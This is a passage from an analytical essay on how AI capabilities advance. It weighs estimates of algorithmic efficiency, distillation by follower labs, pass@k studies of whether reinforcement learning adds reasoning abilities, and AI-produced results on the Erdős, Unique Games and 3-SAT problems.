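where *C* is a model's ability and *F* is the number of arithmetic operations in its training. The slope *k* is the gain in ability from extra compute when the methods stay the same. The last term, *b*, stands for the quality of the methods and data. When *b* rises, a developer needs less compute for the same ability.

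To find the slope *k*, Ho and colleagues needed models of different sizes trained with the same recipe. Meta's Llama series provided three families of four models each. Their average slope was 0.168, so ten times as much compute adds about 0.39 to a model's ability. Ho and colleagues then used that slope to calculate *b* for the other models, and found that *b* rose by 0.297 a year among frontier models. The compute needed for a given ability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

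The result depends heavily on *k*. The slope from the Llama 2 family gives a factor of 4, while the slope from Llama 3.1 gives 20. If extra compute adds little ability, more of the improvement over time has to come from better methods. Across the three families, the estimates run from 1, which would mean no progress, to 50.

The same equation gives a rough estimate of the performance effect. With training compute fixed, better methods alone would have raised ability by about 0.3 a year. The best models improved by about 0.55 a year, so methods would account for roughly half of their progress. *My picture of the present in AI*, a researcher's overview from 2026, gives a higher guess of perhaps 60% or 80%.

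### Why estimates run from 3-fold to 60-fold

An earlier study, also led by Anson Ho, found that the compute needed for a given pretraining result fell about 3-fold a year between 2012 and 2023. In January 2025, Amodei estimated that training costs fell "maybe ~4x" a year, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO addresses Claude Sonnet rumors and puts Deepseek progress in perspective*. Aaron Scher's *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, from December 2025, estimated 16-fold to 60-fold a year.

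To measure catch-up progress, Scher took a series of scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index and, for each score, drew a line through the models that had reached it with less training compute than any earlier model. The compute needed fell 16-fold a year on the median line, and about 60-fold on an average weighted by Scher's own judgement. Individual lines ranged from 2-fold to about 30,000-fold, and some had only two or three models on them. Scher expected a fall of about 20-fold over the following year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

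One critic objected that two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, accounted for these results. Many people in the field think that the developers of both used huge amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods, which would make the models unusually easy to match with less compute. Scher reran the analysis without them. The weighted average fell from 57-fold to 44-fold, and the median stayed at 16-fold. The critic accepted that the original claim was wrong but still thought the figures were too high, because developers may have trained later models more closely on the tests, and because later models more often reason at length before answering, which moves some of the compute from training to inference. Still, the critic forecast that the compute needed to match DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a Chinese open-weight model, would fall about 13-fold in a year, which is well inside Scher's range.

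So the two inefficient models don't explain most of the difference between 3-fold and 16-fold. The older study covered only pretraining, while Scher's index also includes gains from later stages of training. Scher also kept distilled models, which Ho and colleagues left out of their 6-fold estimate. Scher's figure is therefore a better guide to how quickly a known capability becomes cheap to reproduce, while the lower figures better reflect how quickly methods improve at the frontier.

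These estimates are all imprecise. Epoch AI's essay on software progress, also by Ho, cites published estimates ranging from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Ho's own best guess, counting every stage of training, was about 10-fold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. The essay also describes the researcher Parker Whitfill's objection that the 2024 study assumes all developers have equally good methods at any given time. Without that assumption, estimated progress could be as much as nine times slower.

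A rate of 10-fold a year would also imply a millionfold gain in the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3. Ho doubts that model design changed enough to explain this, but better data might. Developers used to train on raw web pages. They now process their text heavily, have other models write some of it, and choose it to suit the tasks they care about. Imitating another model can have a large effect on its own. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities using 3% of the compute.

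If most of the gain comes from data, that supports the access account, because a company that pays experts to write problems and solutions is buying knowledge that people already have. The support is weaker where models produce new training material themselves and a computer checks it.

### Gains that only large training runs receive

Some methods save much more compute in large training runs than in small ones, which may also explain why the measured totals are so high. Gundlach and colleagues trained small language models with and without the main improvements and measured how much more compute the older versions needed. Most changes reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of 2. Together, they reduced it by a factor of 7.9, compared with the 21.7 expected from multiplying the separate savings. Adding published estimates for the changes they had not tested brought the total to about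 76-fold, far below the 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023 estimated in the 2024 study.

Most of the missing gain seems to come from the switch from LSTMs, the design of many language models before 2017, to transformers. An LSTM processes text in order and carries forward a running summary, while each position in a transformer can draw directly on all the earlier ones. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a loose standard of prediction and 29 times less to reach a stricter one. Extending this trend to the training runs of 2023 gives a 352-fold reduction in compute. Developers also learned to balance model size better against the amount of training text, which reduces compute another 3.7-fold at that scale, and the remaining changes reduce it 2.6-fold. Multiplied together, these reductions come to about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year.

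That is still a factor of 6.5 below the earlier total, and it depends on a long extrapolation. Epoch AI notes that the experiments used at most 10¹⁸ operations, and fewer than 10¹⁷ for the LSTMs, but drew conclusions about runs of up to 10²³. The largest figures are therefore uncertain, though the experiments themselves did show the gap between the two designs widening.

Better methods brought modest gains for people with small budgets. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that these methods made a run of 10¹⁶ operations perhaps 20 times more efficient, less than the 32-fold gain that a decade of hardware improvement would bring if chips doubled in efficiency every two years. Most people who benefited from the transformer did so by using models that large companies had trained.

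Scale dependence also makes it hard to say how fast methods are improving now. If developers kept training larger models with mixture of experts, a technique in which only part of the network works on each token, their efficiency measured against an LSTM would grow about 63% a year, even if nobody invented anything new. There would be no growth measured against an ordinary transformer, because the technique gives the same 2-fold saving over a transformer at every scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, guesses that AI companies measure their progress every few months, which would keep an outdated baseline from distorting their own figures much.

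### What the leading developers keep to themselves

Better methods lower costs for outsiders only if outsiders learn about them. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, looked for private advantages in 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They attributed differences in scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, to training compute, release period and developer, and any remaining differences to the individual model.

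In one study, ten times as much compute would take a model from 50% to about 69%. Shared improvements in method cut the compute needed for the same performance by a factor of 7.5 between early 2023 and late 2024. Compared with small developers, DeepSeek used its compute 2.3 times as efficiently and Microsoft about 60 times as efficiently. Even within one company, a model near the bottom of the efficiency range needed about 41 times as much compute as one near the top.

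These advantages mattered mostly for small models. Among major developers, the compute needed for a fairly low score fell 50-fold, with shared and private methods contributing about equally. At the frontier, compute accounted for 77% of the score of the best early model, Llama 2 70B, and 88% of the score of the best late model, GPT-4.5. Estimated training compute grew nearly 5,000-fold between the two.

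Mertens and colleagues count a developer's teacher models, the stronger models it distils from, as part of its private technology, so a private advantage in this study can come from imitation rather than invention. Microsoft's Phi models are a well-known case of training on text that other models wrote, so part of that 60-fold advantage probably comes from imitation.

The frontier result fits the access account, in which progress on the hardest tasks should come mainly from spending more. It is hard to reconcile with the estimate from Ho and colleagues that methods contributed about half. The choice of GPT-4.5 as the endpoint may explain some of the difference, since that model was inefficient even by OpenAI's own standards. The difference may also arise because companies usually keep their training compute secret, so both studies rely partly on outsiders' guesses.

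### Claude models below 10²⁶ operations

On 4 December 2026 Anthropic said that most of the Claude models it released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took considerably fewer. They include some that advanced the frontier. The operation counts include reinforcement learning, according to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*. IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进* reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said outsiders generally overestimate the compute behind Claude and that much of the recent improvement came from better algorithms. McCandlish also said that Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors.

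In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, published the company's pretraining losses. As summarised in 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Kaplan argues that better algorithms have accounted for most of the growth in capabilities in recent years, and that a developer might stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10²⁶ operations in a single run.

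This counts against the version of the access account in which the best models improve only because companies pay for ever larger training runs. If some models advanced the frontier while staying under the ceiling, something besides the size of the run must have contributed substantially. The evidence would be stronger if Anthropic had given a figure for each model, because we can't tell from a ceiling how much compute grew below it. The word "most" also allows exceptions. The Mythos and Fable models could have used more compute, as Vladimir Nesov pointed out in a reply to backslashN, and Fable models set several of the year's records.

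A cheap final training run can also follow a lot of expensive work. Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because companies need it for experiments, synthetic data and RL. If a company tries hundreds of recipes before choosing one, the cost of the final run leaves out most of what it spent developing the model. A competitor who learned the recipe would avoid that extra spending.

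*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports, from OpenAI's figures, that the company's log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Better algorithms, better data or more compute could have caused the faster decline.

On balance, the disclosure favours the intelligence account, but only on whether progress needs ever more spending. Neither company's figures show whether the new methods made models better at working things out or gave them a better selection of human knowledge. Which they did depends on what the models can do after training that they couldn't do before.

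### What followers gain from leaders

Developers with less money have stayed close to the leaders. Fogelson and colleagues cite research showing that cheaper open-weight models often match expensive closed ones in less than a year. Many of the strongest open-weight models come from China, and ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, has collected several estimates of how far Chinese developers are behind and how much their progress depends on the work of American developers.

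Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models lag American ones by about seven months on average, measured by release date. The ChinaTalk essay would add about two months, because Anthropic and OpenAI often use their best models internally for months before releasing them. For the lag without imitation, the essay relies on an estimate from the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank. The top American companies have roughly 16 times as much compute as Chinese ones, which IFP calculates should give them a lead of about 13 months, based on how capabilities have grown with compute in the past. IFP estimates that distillation recovers about 6.5 of those months, which leaves a lag close to the one Epoch AI observed. ChinaTalk concludes that China is 6 to 7 months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't follow American developers.

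The agreement is encouraging, but evidence on distillation is scarce, and IFP calibrated its estimate partly on DeepSeek's distillation experiments. The lag could also be shorter than 13 months because Chinese developers have more efficient methods. ChinaTalk doubts this, since companies with more compute can run more experiments, and the efficiency of 2.3 that Mertens and colleagues found for DeepSeek is little evidence against this view.

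Distillation is only one of the ways followers benefit from leaders' work, so the essay's preferred term is "drafting", after cyclists who save energy by riding close behind a leader. A company that waits a few months can buy the same datasets and RL tasks for far less than the first customers paid. It may also learn from published research, gossip or stolen secrets.

These estimates may soon be tested, because Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and try to detect people who collect outputs for training. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that this has cut the data distillers obtain by 90% to 99%. If the defences hold and distillation does save followers six months, they should fall further behind. But customers can still see the commands their agents run, so a follower can train on those and check the resulting code with ordinary tests. Researchers have also trained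 models to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary.

All this fits the access account, but only for the followers. By ChinaTalk's estimate, they would still have reached the same level alone, about half a year later.

### Whether cheap models eventually match the best

In *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, Gundlach and colleagues predict convergence even without copying. Its speed depends on how quickly a developer with a small budget approaches the lowest possible pretraining loss. With standard methods, a developer needs about 90 times as much compute to halve its distance from that minimum. However much the leader spends, its lead can't exceed the smaller developer's distance from the minimum, which shrinks as chips and methods improve.

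According to *AI* (2026), a summary of the argument from the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, better methods double the value of a given amount of compute every eight months, and better hardware doubles the compute a dollar buys about every two years. Together these give a developer with a fixed budget about four times as much effective compute each year, so the developer's distance from the floor halves about every three and a quarter years.

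The later work on scale-dependent methods suggests that this rate is too fast for small developers. If their methods improved only as much as Gundlach and colleagues estimate for runs of 10¹⁶ operations, the gap would halve about every seven years. A budget of $1,000 buys a considerably larger run, so the true halving time probably lies between the two estimates. The gap would close more slowly still if developers kept their improvements secret. Fogelson and colleagues argue that it must still close eventually, provided that shared progress never stops completely.

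As with chess engines, the difference users notice between models depends on the measure. Fogelson and colleagues imagined a cheap model that starts level with GPT-4 and then improves along METR's trend more slowly than the frontier does. On tasks of four minutes, one hour or four hours, the gap in success rates widens and then disappears, while the gap in time horizon keeps growing.

So far, followers have kept pace with the leaders more than they have caught up. In January 2025 Amodei judged that DeepSeek had come close to American models that were 7 to 10 months older. Almost two years later, Anthropic put its lead over the main Chinese developers at 6 to 12 months, according to Dima's *Pariul riscant al Anthropic în plină cursă globală pentru inteligența artificială* (2026). At the recent rate of 14 points a year, a seven-month lag equals about 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index.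 If time horizons grow sevenfold a year, the same lag means the leader can handle tasks about three times as long.

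## Whether training adds abilities or makes existing ones cheaper to reach

When a model's scores rise after reinforcement learning (RL), as they usually do, the model may have learned to do something new, or it may now do reliably what it could already do by luck. Researchers can test which explanation is right more directly than they can test most claims about AI progress, because they have copies of many open-weight models from before and after RL.

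### Similar losses and very different scores

RL comes after pretraining, so pretraining loss does not depend on it, as Kaplan points out. Kaplan therefore compared models' losses with their scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). 机器之心 reports these figures:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
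| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

Losses can be compared only between models from the same company, as Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, notes.

From GPT-4o to o3, the loss barely changed while the score rose by 22 points. On the public index, a 5-point increase corresponded to roughly a doubling of the time horizon. If the same is about true of Anthropic's version, o3 could handle tasks around 20 times as long as GPT-4o could. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four OpenAI models but scores 12 points below o3. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to set a lower limit on what a model can do but no upper limit.

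Pretraining still mattered. Neither GPT-4o nor GPT-4.5 reasoned at length before answering, and GPT-4.5, with its lower loss, scored 10 points higher.

The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of RL. Both o1 and o3 reason at length before they answer, and OpenAI's Pachocki conceded that loss can't measure the gain from this. The Claude figures don't isolate RL either. The score rose by 2.9 points from 3.5 to 3.6 Sonnet and by 7.6 points from 3.6 to 3.7 Sonnet, the first Claude model that could reason at length. RL trains a model to use that reasoning well, so it is hard to say how many points came from RL and how many from longer reasoning.

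The timing of the industry's progress also suggests that RL had a large effect. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90% acceleration in the best ECI scores to April 2024, roughly when reasoning models and heavier RL arrived. In a late-2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist broke the trend down by company and found that OpenAI's models were responsible for the 2024 speedup, while Anthropic's trend roughly doubled in slope only in late 2025. Others have credited the later change to coding agents, which were by then good enough to help with AI development. nostalgebraist suspects that both companies got the same one-time speedup from large-scale RL for reasoning, with Anthropic getting it later. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could already reason at length in February 2025, so this explanation works only if Anthropic expanded its RL considerably after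 that.

Since early 2026, progress in loss has instead sped up more than progress in scores. Cotra and Denain calculated that OpenAI's loss began to fall about seven times as fast, but 机器之心 notes that ECI scores did not accelerate to the same degree.

This evidence shows that something after pretraining raised scores a great deal, but not whether it added abilities or drew out existing ones. If RL draws out abilities that pretraining created, as Pachocki argues, GPT-4o could already do much of what o3 could, whereas if RL creates abilities, it couldn't. The loss would be the same in both cases, so we need to give the earlier model more attempts to tell them apart.

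### Counting attempts

Suppose a model solves a problem on a fraction *p* of its attempts, and the attempts are independent. All *k* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*, so the chance of at least one success is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

A model that solves a problem on 2% of attempts has an 87% chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts. If RL raises the success rate to 80%, the average number of attempts needed falls from 50 to 1.25, but the model could already solve the problem before training. If the success rate was zero before training, no number of attempts would have helped, and training that raises it to 80% has added an ability.

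Researchers usually average pass@k over all the problems in a benchmark. With one attempt, the average depends heavily on how reliable the model is, but with hundreds of attempts it gets closer to the share of problems the model can solve at all. A model can therefore be far ahead on one measure and behind on the other. For example, a model might have a 2% chance of solving each problem before RL, and afterwards an 80% chance on half of them and no chance on the rest. RL would then have raised its score from 2% to 40% with one attempt, but lowered it from 99% to 50% with 256 attempts.

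### Giving base models hundreds of attempts

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found something like this in real models. They compared base models, which have had pretraining but no RL, with versions that other teams had trained with RL using automatically checked answers. For mathematics, they tested Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion on six benchmarks, ranging from school word problems to the AIME competition. They also tested programming and problems with images, using starting models that already had some training beyond pretraining. Both models in each pair received the same prompt and could write up to 16,384 tokens.

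The RL-trained models scored higher than the base models when given one attempt per problem. As the number of attempts, *k*, rose into the tens or hundreds, the base models overtook them on every benchmark. On Minerva, one of the mathematics sets, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9% ahead at *k* = 128. On AIME, another RL-trained model started almost 30% ahead of its base model but eventually lost the lead. The pattern was the same for programming and image problems.

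Further checks supported the idea that RL had mostly made the model more likely to produce solutions its base could already reach. On AIME, the base could solve nearly all the problems that the RL-trained model could. On Minerva, RL increased the number of problems with success rates near 100% and reduced the number with low but nonzero rates, but it also increased the number that the model never solved. When Yue and colleagues ran the training themselves, the one-attempt score on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5, while the 256-attempt score declined.

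They also measured the probability that the base model assigned to the RL-trained model's answers. It was high, similar to the probability of the base model's own most likely answers. This test covered only two AIME problems, with 16 answers from each model, so it adds little evidence on its own.

An RL-trained model may fall behind its base model over many attempts because RL makes its answers less varied. Yue and colleagues raised the randomness of an RL-trained model's output until it was as varied as the base model's. The RL-trained model then did slightly better over many attempts but remained behind, so reduced variety explains only part of the gap. Generating 32 attempts per problem during training instead of 8 also helped slightly, but the base model still did better when both models had enough attempts.

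This is good evidence for the access account, within the range it covers. RL greatly reduced the number of attempts needed to get a correct answer, but it did not increase the number of problems the model could solve given enough attempts. It also left much room for improvement. Yue and colleagues compared six RL algorithms and found that the trained model's score with one attempt was always more than 40 points below its base model's score with 256. If RL only draws out existing ability, it could keep raising scores for a long time before reaching the limit of that ability, so the continued rise in frontier scores doesn't refute the access account.

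Whether a solution is "within reach" depends partly on how the experimenters ran the model. At each step, the software chose only from the most likely tokens, which together made up 95% of the probability. The model therefore could not produce a solution that needed any other token, though it might have with a different setting.

### Why a problem the model never solves teaches it nothing

The most common algorithm in these experiments, called GRPO, has a feature that could keep RL inside the base model's range. It generates a group of attempts at one problem and gives each a reward *r*, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. It then calculates each attempt's advantage:

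advantage = (*r* − group average) / group standard deviation

The algorithm makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose one attempt in a group of eight succeeds. The average reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so each failure has an advantage of about −0.4, while the rare success has one of about +2.6 and the algorithm strongly reinforces it.

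If all eight attempts at a problem fail, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, identify this as the reason ordinary RL stalls on the hardest problems. A problem with a zero success rate never contributes to training, but one with a 2% success rate yields at least one success in about 15% of groups of eight, so the model will learn from it if it comes up often enough.

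That argument holds for a single problem considered alone. But a model uses the same parameters for every problem, so what it learns from easier ones could raise its success rate on a hard one above zero. This mostly didn't happen when Cai and colleagues tested five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on AIME and MATH-500. Ordinary RL lowered the average 256-attempt score by 0.5 percentage points, less than the losses Yue and colleagues found.

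Their own method did expand the range of problems the models could solve. They first gave a model 256 attempts at each training problem to find those it rarely or never solved. A teacher model then wrote worked solutions for 20 problems near the limit of what the model could solve. The model trained on these solutions and then underwent ordinary RL. After three rounds, the 256-attempt score was 9.8 points above the base models' average.

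This result is consistent with both accounts. The missing ideas came from a teacher, which fits the access account. But the students also scored higher on test problems for which they had seen no worked solution, and a few dozen examples can't have contained all the answers, so the students must have learned something they could apply to new problems.

Distillation had a similar effect in the study by Yue and colleagues. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning clearly outperformed its base model, however many attempts each was given. Imitation therefore gave the model abilities that RL alone did not, although it is usually used to argue for the access account. The result does not show how R1 acquired those abilities, since DeepSeek had trained R1 with RL.

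### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 independent random guesses would have a 64% chance of including the right one. A base model's guesses are better than random, so a high score over many attempts could reflect luck as well as ability.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* that this explains much of the apparent advantage of base models. They propose a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt only if both the answer and the written reasoning (the chain of thought, or CoT) are correct. They used an 8-billion-parameter model to judge the reasoning and confirmed the model's reliability with manual checks.

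On this measure, a 32-billion-parameter model trained with RL by a project called DAPO stayed ahead of its base at every value of *K* tested, up to 1,024. Yue and colleagues had tested a DAPO model of the same size, and its base overtook it when only the final answer counted. The scoring rule therefore seems to account for much of the disagreement.

To check for lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues examined by hand the reasoning behind some of the rarest successes, on problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of its attempts. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems on the school-level set and for five of six on AIME, where they excluded a seventh because the model had skipped steps. The RL-trained model did no better, with 23 of 25 and four of six. Luck is also a poor explanation for the programming results, because a program that passes a full set of tests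 is very unlikely to be a guess.

These checks make it unlikely that base models succeeded mainly by luck, at least on the easier problems, but six AIME problems are too few to settle the question for hard ones. A weakness of the stricter measure is that it requires reasoning to be complete as well as accurate, so a base model that has the right idea but skips steps would fail. RL may partly teach models to write their steps down.

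Wen and colleagues also offer a proof that rewarding correct answers improves reasoning, even if nobody grades the reasoning. Let α be the chance of a correct answer after sound reasoning, and β the chance after flawed reasoning. The proof assumes that α is larger than β. If *q* is the current share of attempts with sound reasoning and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards, then for large groups the expected advantages are

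sound reasoning: (1 − *q*)(α − β) / σ

flawed reasoning: −*q*(α − β) / σ

For example, suppose 20% of attempts reason soundly, and that sound attempts get the answer right 90% of the time and flawed ones 30% of the time. The expected advantage is about +0.97 for sound reasoning and −0.24 for flawed reasoning, so training shifts the model towards sound reasoning. But the proof requires some attempts to be sound at the start, because otherwise there is no sound reasoning to reinforce. The theorem explains how RL makes sound reasoning more common, which is compatible with what Yue and colleagues found. The challenge to their findings comes from the results with up to 1,024 attempts.

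### Longer training and harder tasks

Another reply is that these experiments stopped RL too early. Wen and colleagues describe several studies whose results differ from those of Yue and colleagues. In one, Liu and colleagues found new reasoning patterns after RL, but also lower scores over many attempts. They suspected that earlier experiments had trained on one subject, such as mathematics, and ended before the models had really begun to explore. Chen and colleagues found statistically significant gains at up to 1,024 attempts, including a lasting gap on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark. The LiveCodeBench result is probably the strongest reply, because it is hard to write a correct program by guessing.

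Yue and colleagues saw the 256-attempt score fall as training went on, so longer training would have to reverse that trend to beat the base model. They left open whether much more RL could do this. Cai and colleagues cite work in which longer, carefully controlled RL extended the range of problems a model could solve. Whether RL adds abilities may therefore depend on how developers run it.

The effect of training also depends on the type of task. Wen and colleagues report that Shojaee and colleagues reproduced the usual pattern on mathematics but found a different one on highly complex puzzles. This could be because such puzzles require many correct steps in a row. RL that only makes each step more reliable can then be enough for a model to solve the whole puzzle. The same may usually be true of tasks that take agents hours.

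It is also uncertain how far the results apply to frontier models. Yue, Wen and Cai tested models with at most 32 billion parameters on a few kinds of task. According to 机器之心, Anthropic runs thousands of RL environments, which are sets of tasks with their own graders. Kaplan warns that limiting only pretraining would push companies towards smaller pretrained models with much heavier RL. That would make sense only if RL can keep compensating for weaker pretraining, either by adding abilities or by drawing on a very large supply of unused ones.

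More RL on a wider range of tasks also makes the result harder to interpret, because people design many of those tasks and decide what the grader rewards. A company with thousands of environments has therefore bought a great deal of human expertise. The model still has to find the successful attempts itself, but the tasks and rewards people choose direct its search.

The UK AI Security Institute compared three generations of models closer to the frontier and found that newer models solved problems older ones never did. The comparison can't isolate the effect of RL, because pretraining improved over the same period.

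### When nobody can check the answer

The pass@k formula counts a problem as solved if any of the attempts is right, but someone who needs the answer has to know which one. If a model with a 2% success rate makes 100 attempts, it will produce about two right answers, and a person who picks one of the 100 answers at random still has only a 2% chance of being right. Yue and colleagues say they use pass@k to find the limits of a model's reasoning, not to measure its practical usefulness.

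Without a way to check answers, people can pick the most common one. This works when the wrong answers are scattered, but fails when the same mistake appears more often than the right answer. In tests by Erol and colleagues, this kind of voting did not save money.

A model that is rarely right needs a more accurate checker than one that is usually right if their accepted answers are to be equally reliable. Suppose a checker accepts every right answer and 5% of wrong ones. If a model succeeds on 2% of attempts, then out of 100 attempts the checker accepts two right answers and about five wrong ones, so only 29% of accepted answers are right. If a model succeeds on 80% of attempts, the same checker accepts 80 right answers and one wrong one, so 99% of accepted answers are right.

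The price of checking answers also matters. If each attempt costs 10 cents and an automatic test checks it for free, finding a right answer costs $5 on average before RL and about 13 cents afterwards. Few customers would mind paying $5 for a valuable result. If an expert charges $20 to check each attempt, the averages rise to $1,005 and about $25. RL cuts the cost 40-fold in both cases, but when an expert has to check the answers, the older model's ability is of almost no practical use.

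The claim that a base model could already solve a problem matters most in fields where answers can be tested easily and reliably, such as programming, matching decompilation and mathematics written for a proof checker. In these fields, a customer can replace a better model with many attempts by a weaker one. A doctor choosing a treatment can't do this, because they can't try 100 suggestions on the patient and keep the best.

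In RL with automatic checks, developers train a model on problems with known answers so that customers can later use it, without a checker, on questions whose answers nobody knows yet. Wen and colleagues found that better reasoning appeared early in training and carried over to test questions the model had not seen, though these were still standard benchmark questions. Skill in competition mathematics may carry over less well to medicine or law, where mistakes can take years to show.

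If a capability means doing a kind of task at a stated level of reliability, then raising a model's success rate from 2% to 80% adds a capability when people have to act on a single answer. When they can easily test many answers, the same increase mostly lowers the cost of getting a correct one, which they could already do by trying repeatedly.

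## Whether AI produces new knowledge or cheaper versions of known work

Giving an older model hundreds of attempts at a task shows whether a newer model has an ability that earlier models lacked. We have to compare AI with human experts to find out whether it adds to what people know. Suppose a wealthy client had asked the best people in a field for a result a few years before a machine produced it. If they could have delivered it, the machine made an existing service cheaper. If they had already tried for years and failed, the client couldn't have bought the result at any price.

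### Results that experts could have supplied

In October 2025 an OpenAI manager claimed that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists these problems, corrected the claim, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*. The site labeled a problem "open" if Bloom didn't know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found solutions in existing papers that he had missed. This was useful, but a specialist with enough time could have found the papers too.

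Mathematicians tried AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, on 67 problems. It slightly improved on the best known solution to 23 of them, matched it on 36 and fell short on the rest. One of the mathematicians, Javier Gómez-Serrano, said in Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) that an expert might have obtained any one of the results with a few months' work. The improvements were new, but by his estimate each might have been had for a few months of a specialist's salary.

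The cost of getting the next result without AI is harder to estimate. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points on a flat sheet can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős had conjectured in 1946 that a simple grid was close to the best arrangement. The model found a better one using tools from algebraic number theory that number theorists had used for decades. According to The Decoder's *The first AI proof worthy of math's top journal landed*, Bloom thought a person would have had to meet four conditions, all of which the model met: spend serious time on the problem, work on the assumption that Erdős was wrong, want to move the construction into more complicated number systems, and know a specialised theory of those systems.

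Of the results on famous problems, this one fits the access account best. Erdős had offered only $500 for a disproof. Someone with more money could perhaps have bought one, but only by finding the right specialist and paying them to try to disprove a conjecture that most experts believed. An Ars Technica article from June, reposted by SoylentNews (2026), concluded that the model had cleverly combined existing ideas without pioneering any new technique.

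### A new code for unique games

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released solutions to hundreds of open problems, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which the computer scientist Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. The conjecture is about lists of equations such as *x* − *y* = 3, in arithmetic that wraps around like the hours on a clock. If some assignment of numbers satisfies every equation, we can find it easily by picking any value for *x* and using the equations to calculate the other unknowns one after another. If the best assignment satisfies only 99% of the equations, this method fails, because one false equation makes every value calculated from it wrong.

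Khot conjectured that it is then NP-hard to find an assignment that satisfies even 1% of the equations. A fast method for an NP-hard problem would also solve a huge range of other problems that most computer scientists believe have no fast method. The conjecture implies that even slightly beating the standard approximations is NP-hard for many optimisation problems.

Researchers prove results like this by translating a known NP-hard problem into equations of the required form. They encode possible solutions with an error-correcting code, which spreads each solution out so that comparing a few symbols will probably expose a mistake. Earlier work relied on the long code and the short code. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture since about 2009, told her husband, Scott Aaronson, that OpenAI's proof used neither. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes her as saying that the proof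 "invents a completely new bizarre code", built recursively.

After her first reaction, Moshkovitz spent weeks studying the proof with Khot and other experts. In her abstract for a later talk, reproduced in *Podcast about the Topic* (Aaronson, 2026), she still identifies the code as the innovation. She calls it "Hadamard with a noise test", after a much older code, so the construction has recognisable precedents.

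People contributed the conjecture and more than twenty years of work around it, and they had come fairly close to proving it. Dor Minzer of MIT had studied related questions for seven years, and in 2026 he proved a weaker statement, the 4-to-1 games conjecture, with the graduate students 费雨缪 and 王硕. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on 'Unique Games' Proof* (2026) recounts that Minzer heard rumours of OpenAI's proof on 11 September. The three posted a 95-page manuscript three days later. Funding those seven years of work would have produced the weaker theorem. Funding another decade might have produced the full one, but nobody could have promised it.

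### A faster method for 3-SAT

The 3-SAT problem is to decide whether *n* switches can be set to satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three switches. Trying every setting takes about 2^*n* steps, and better methods replace the 2 with a smaller number. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, proposed in 1999, held that this number cannot go below some fixed *c* greater than 1, so every method would take at least *c*^*n* steps on hard cases.

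OpenAI's model found an algorithm that takes very roughly e^(*n*/√ln *n*) steps. The average factor per switch is e^(1/√ln *n*), or about 1.59 for a hundred switches, 1.31 for a million and 1.21 for a trillion. This factor keeps falling towards 1, which the hypothesis had ruled out, but so slowly that the algorithm has little immediate practical use. According to UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results*, the algorithm also counts the satisfying settings exactly, which 3-SAT doesn't require, and needs only a modest amount of memory.

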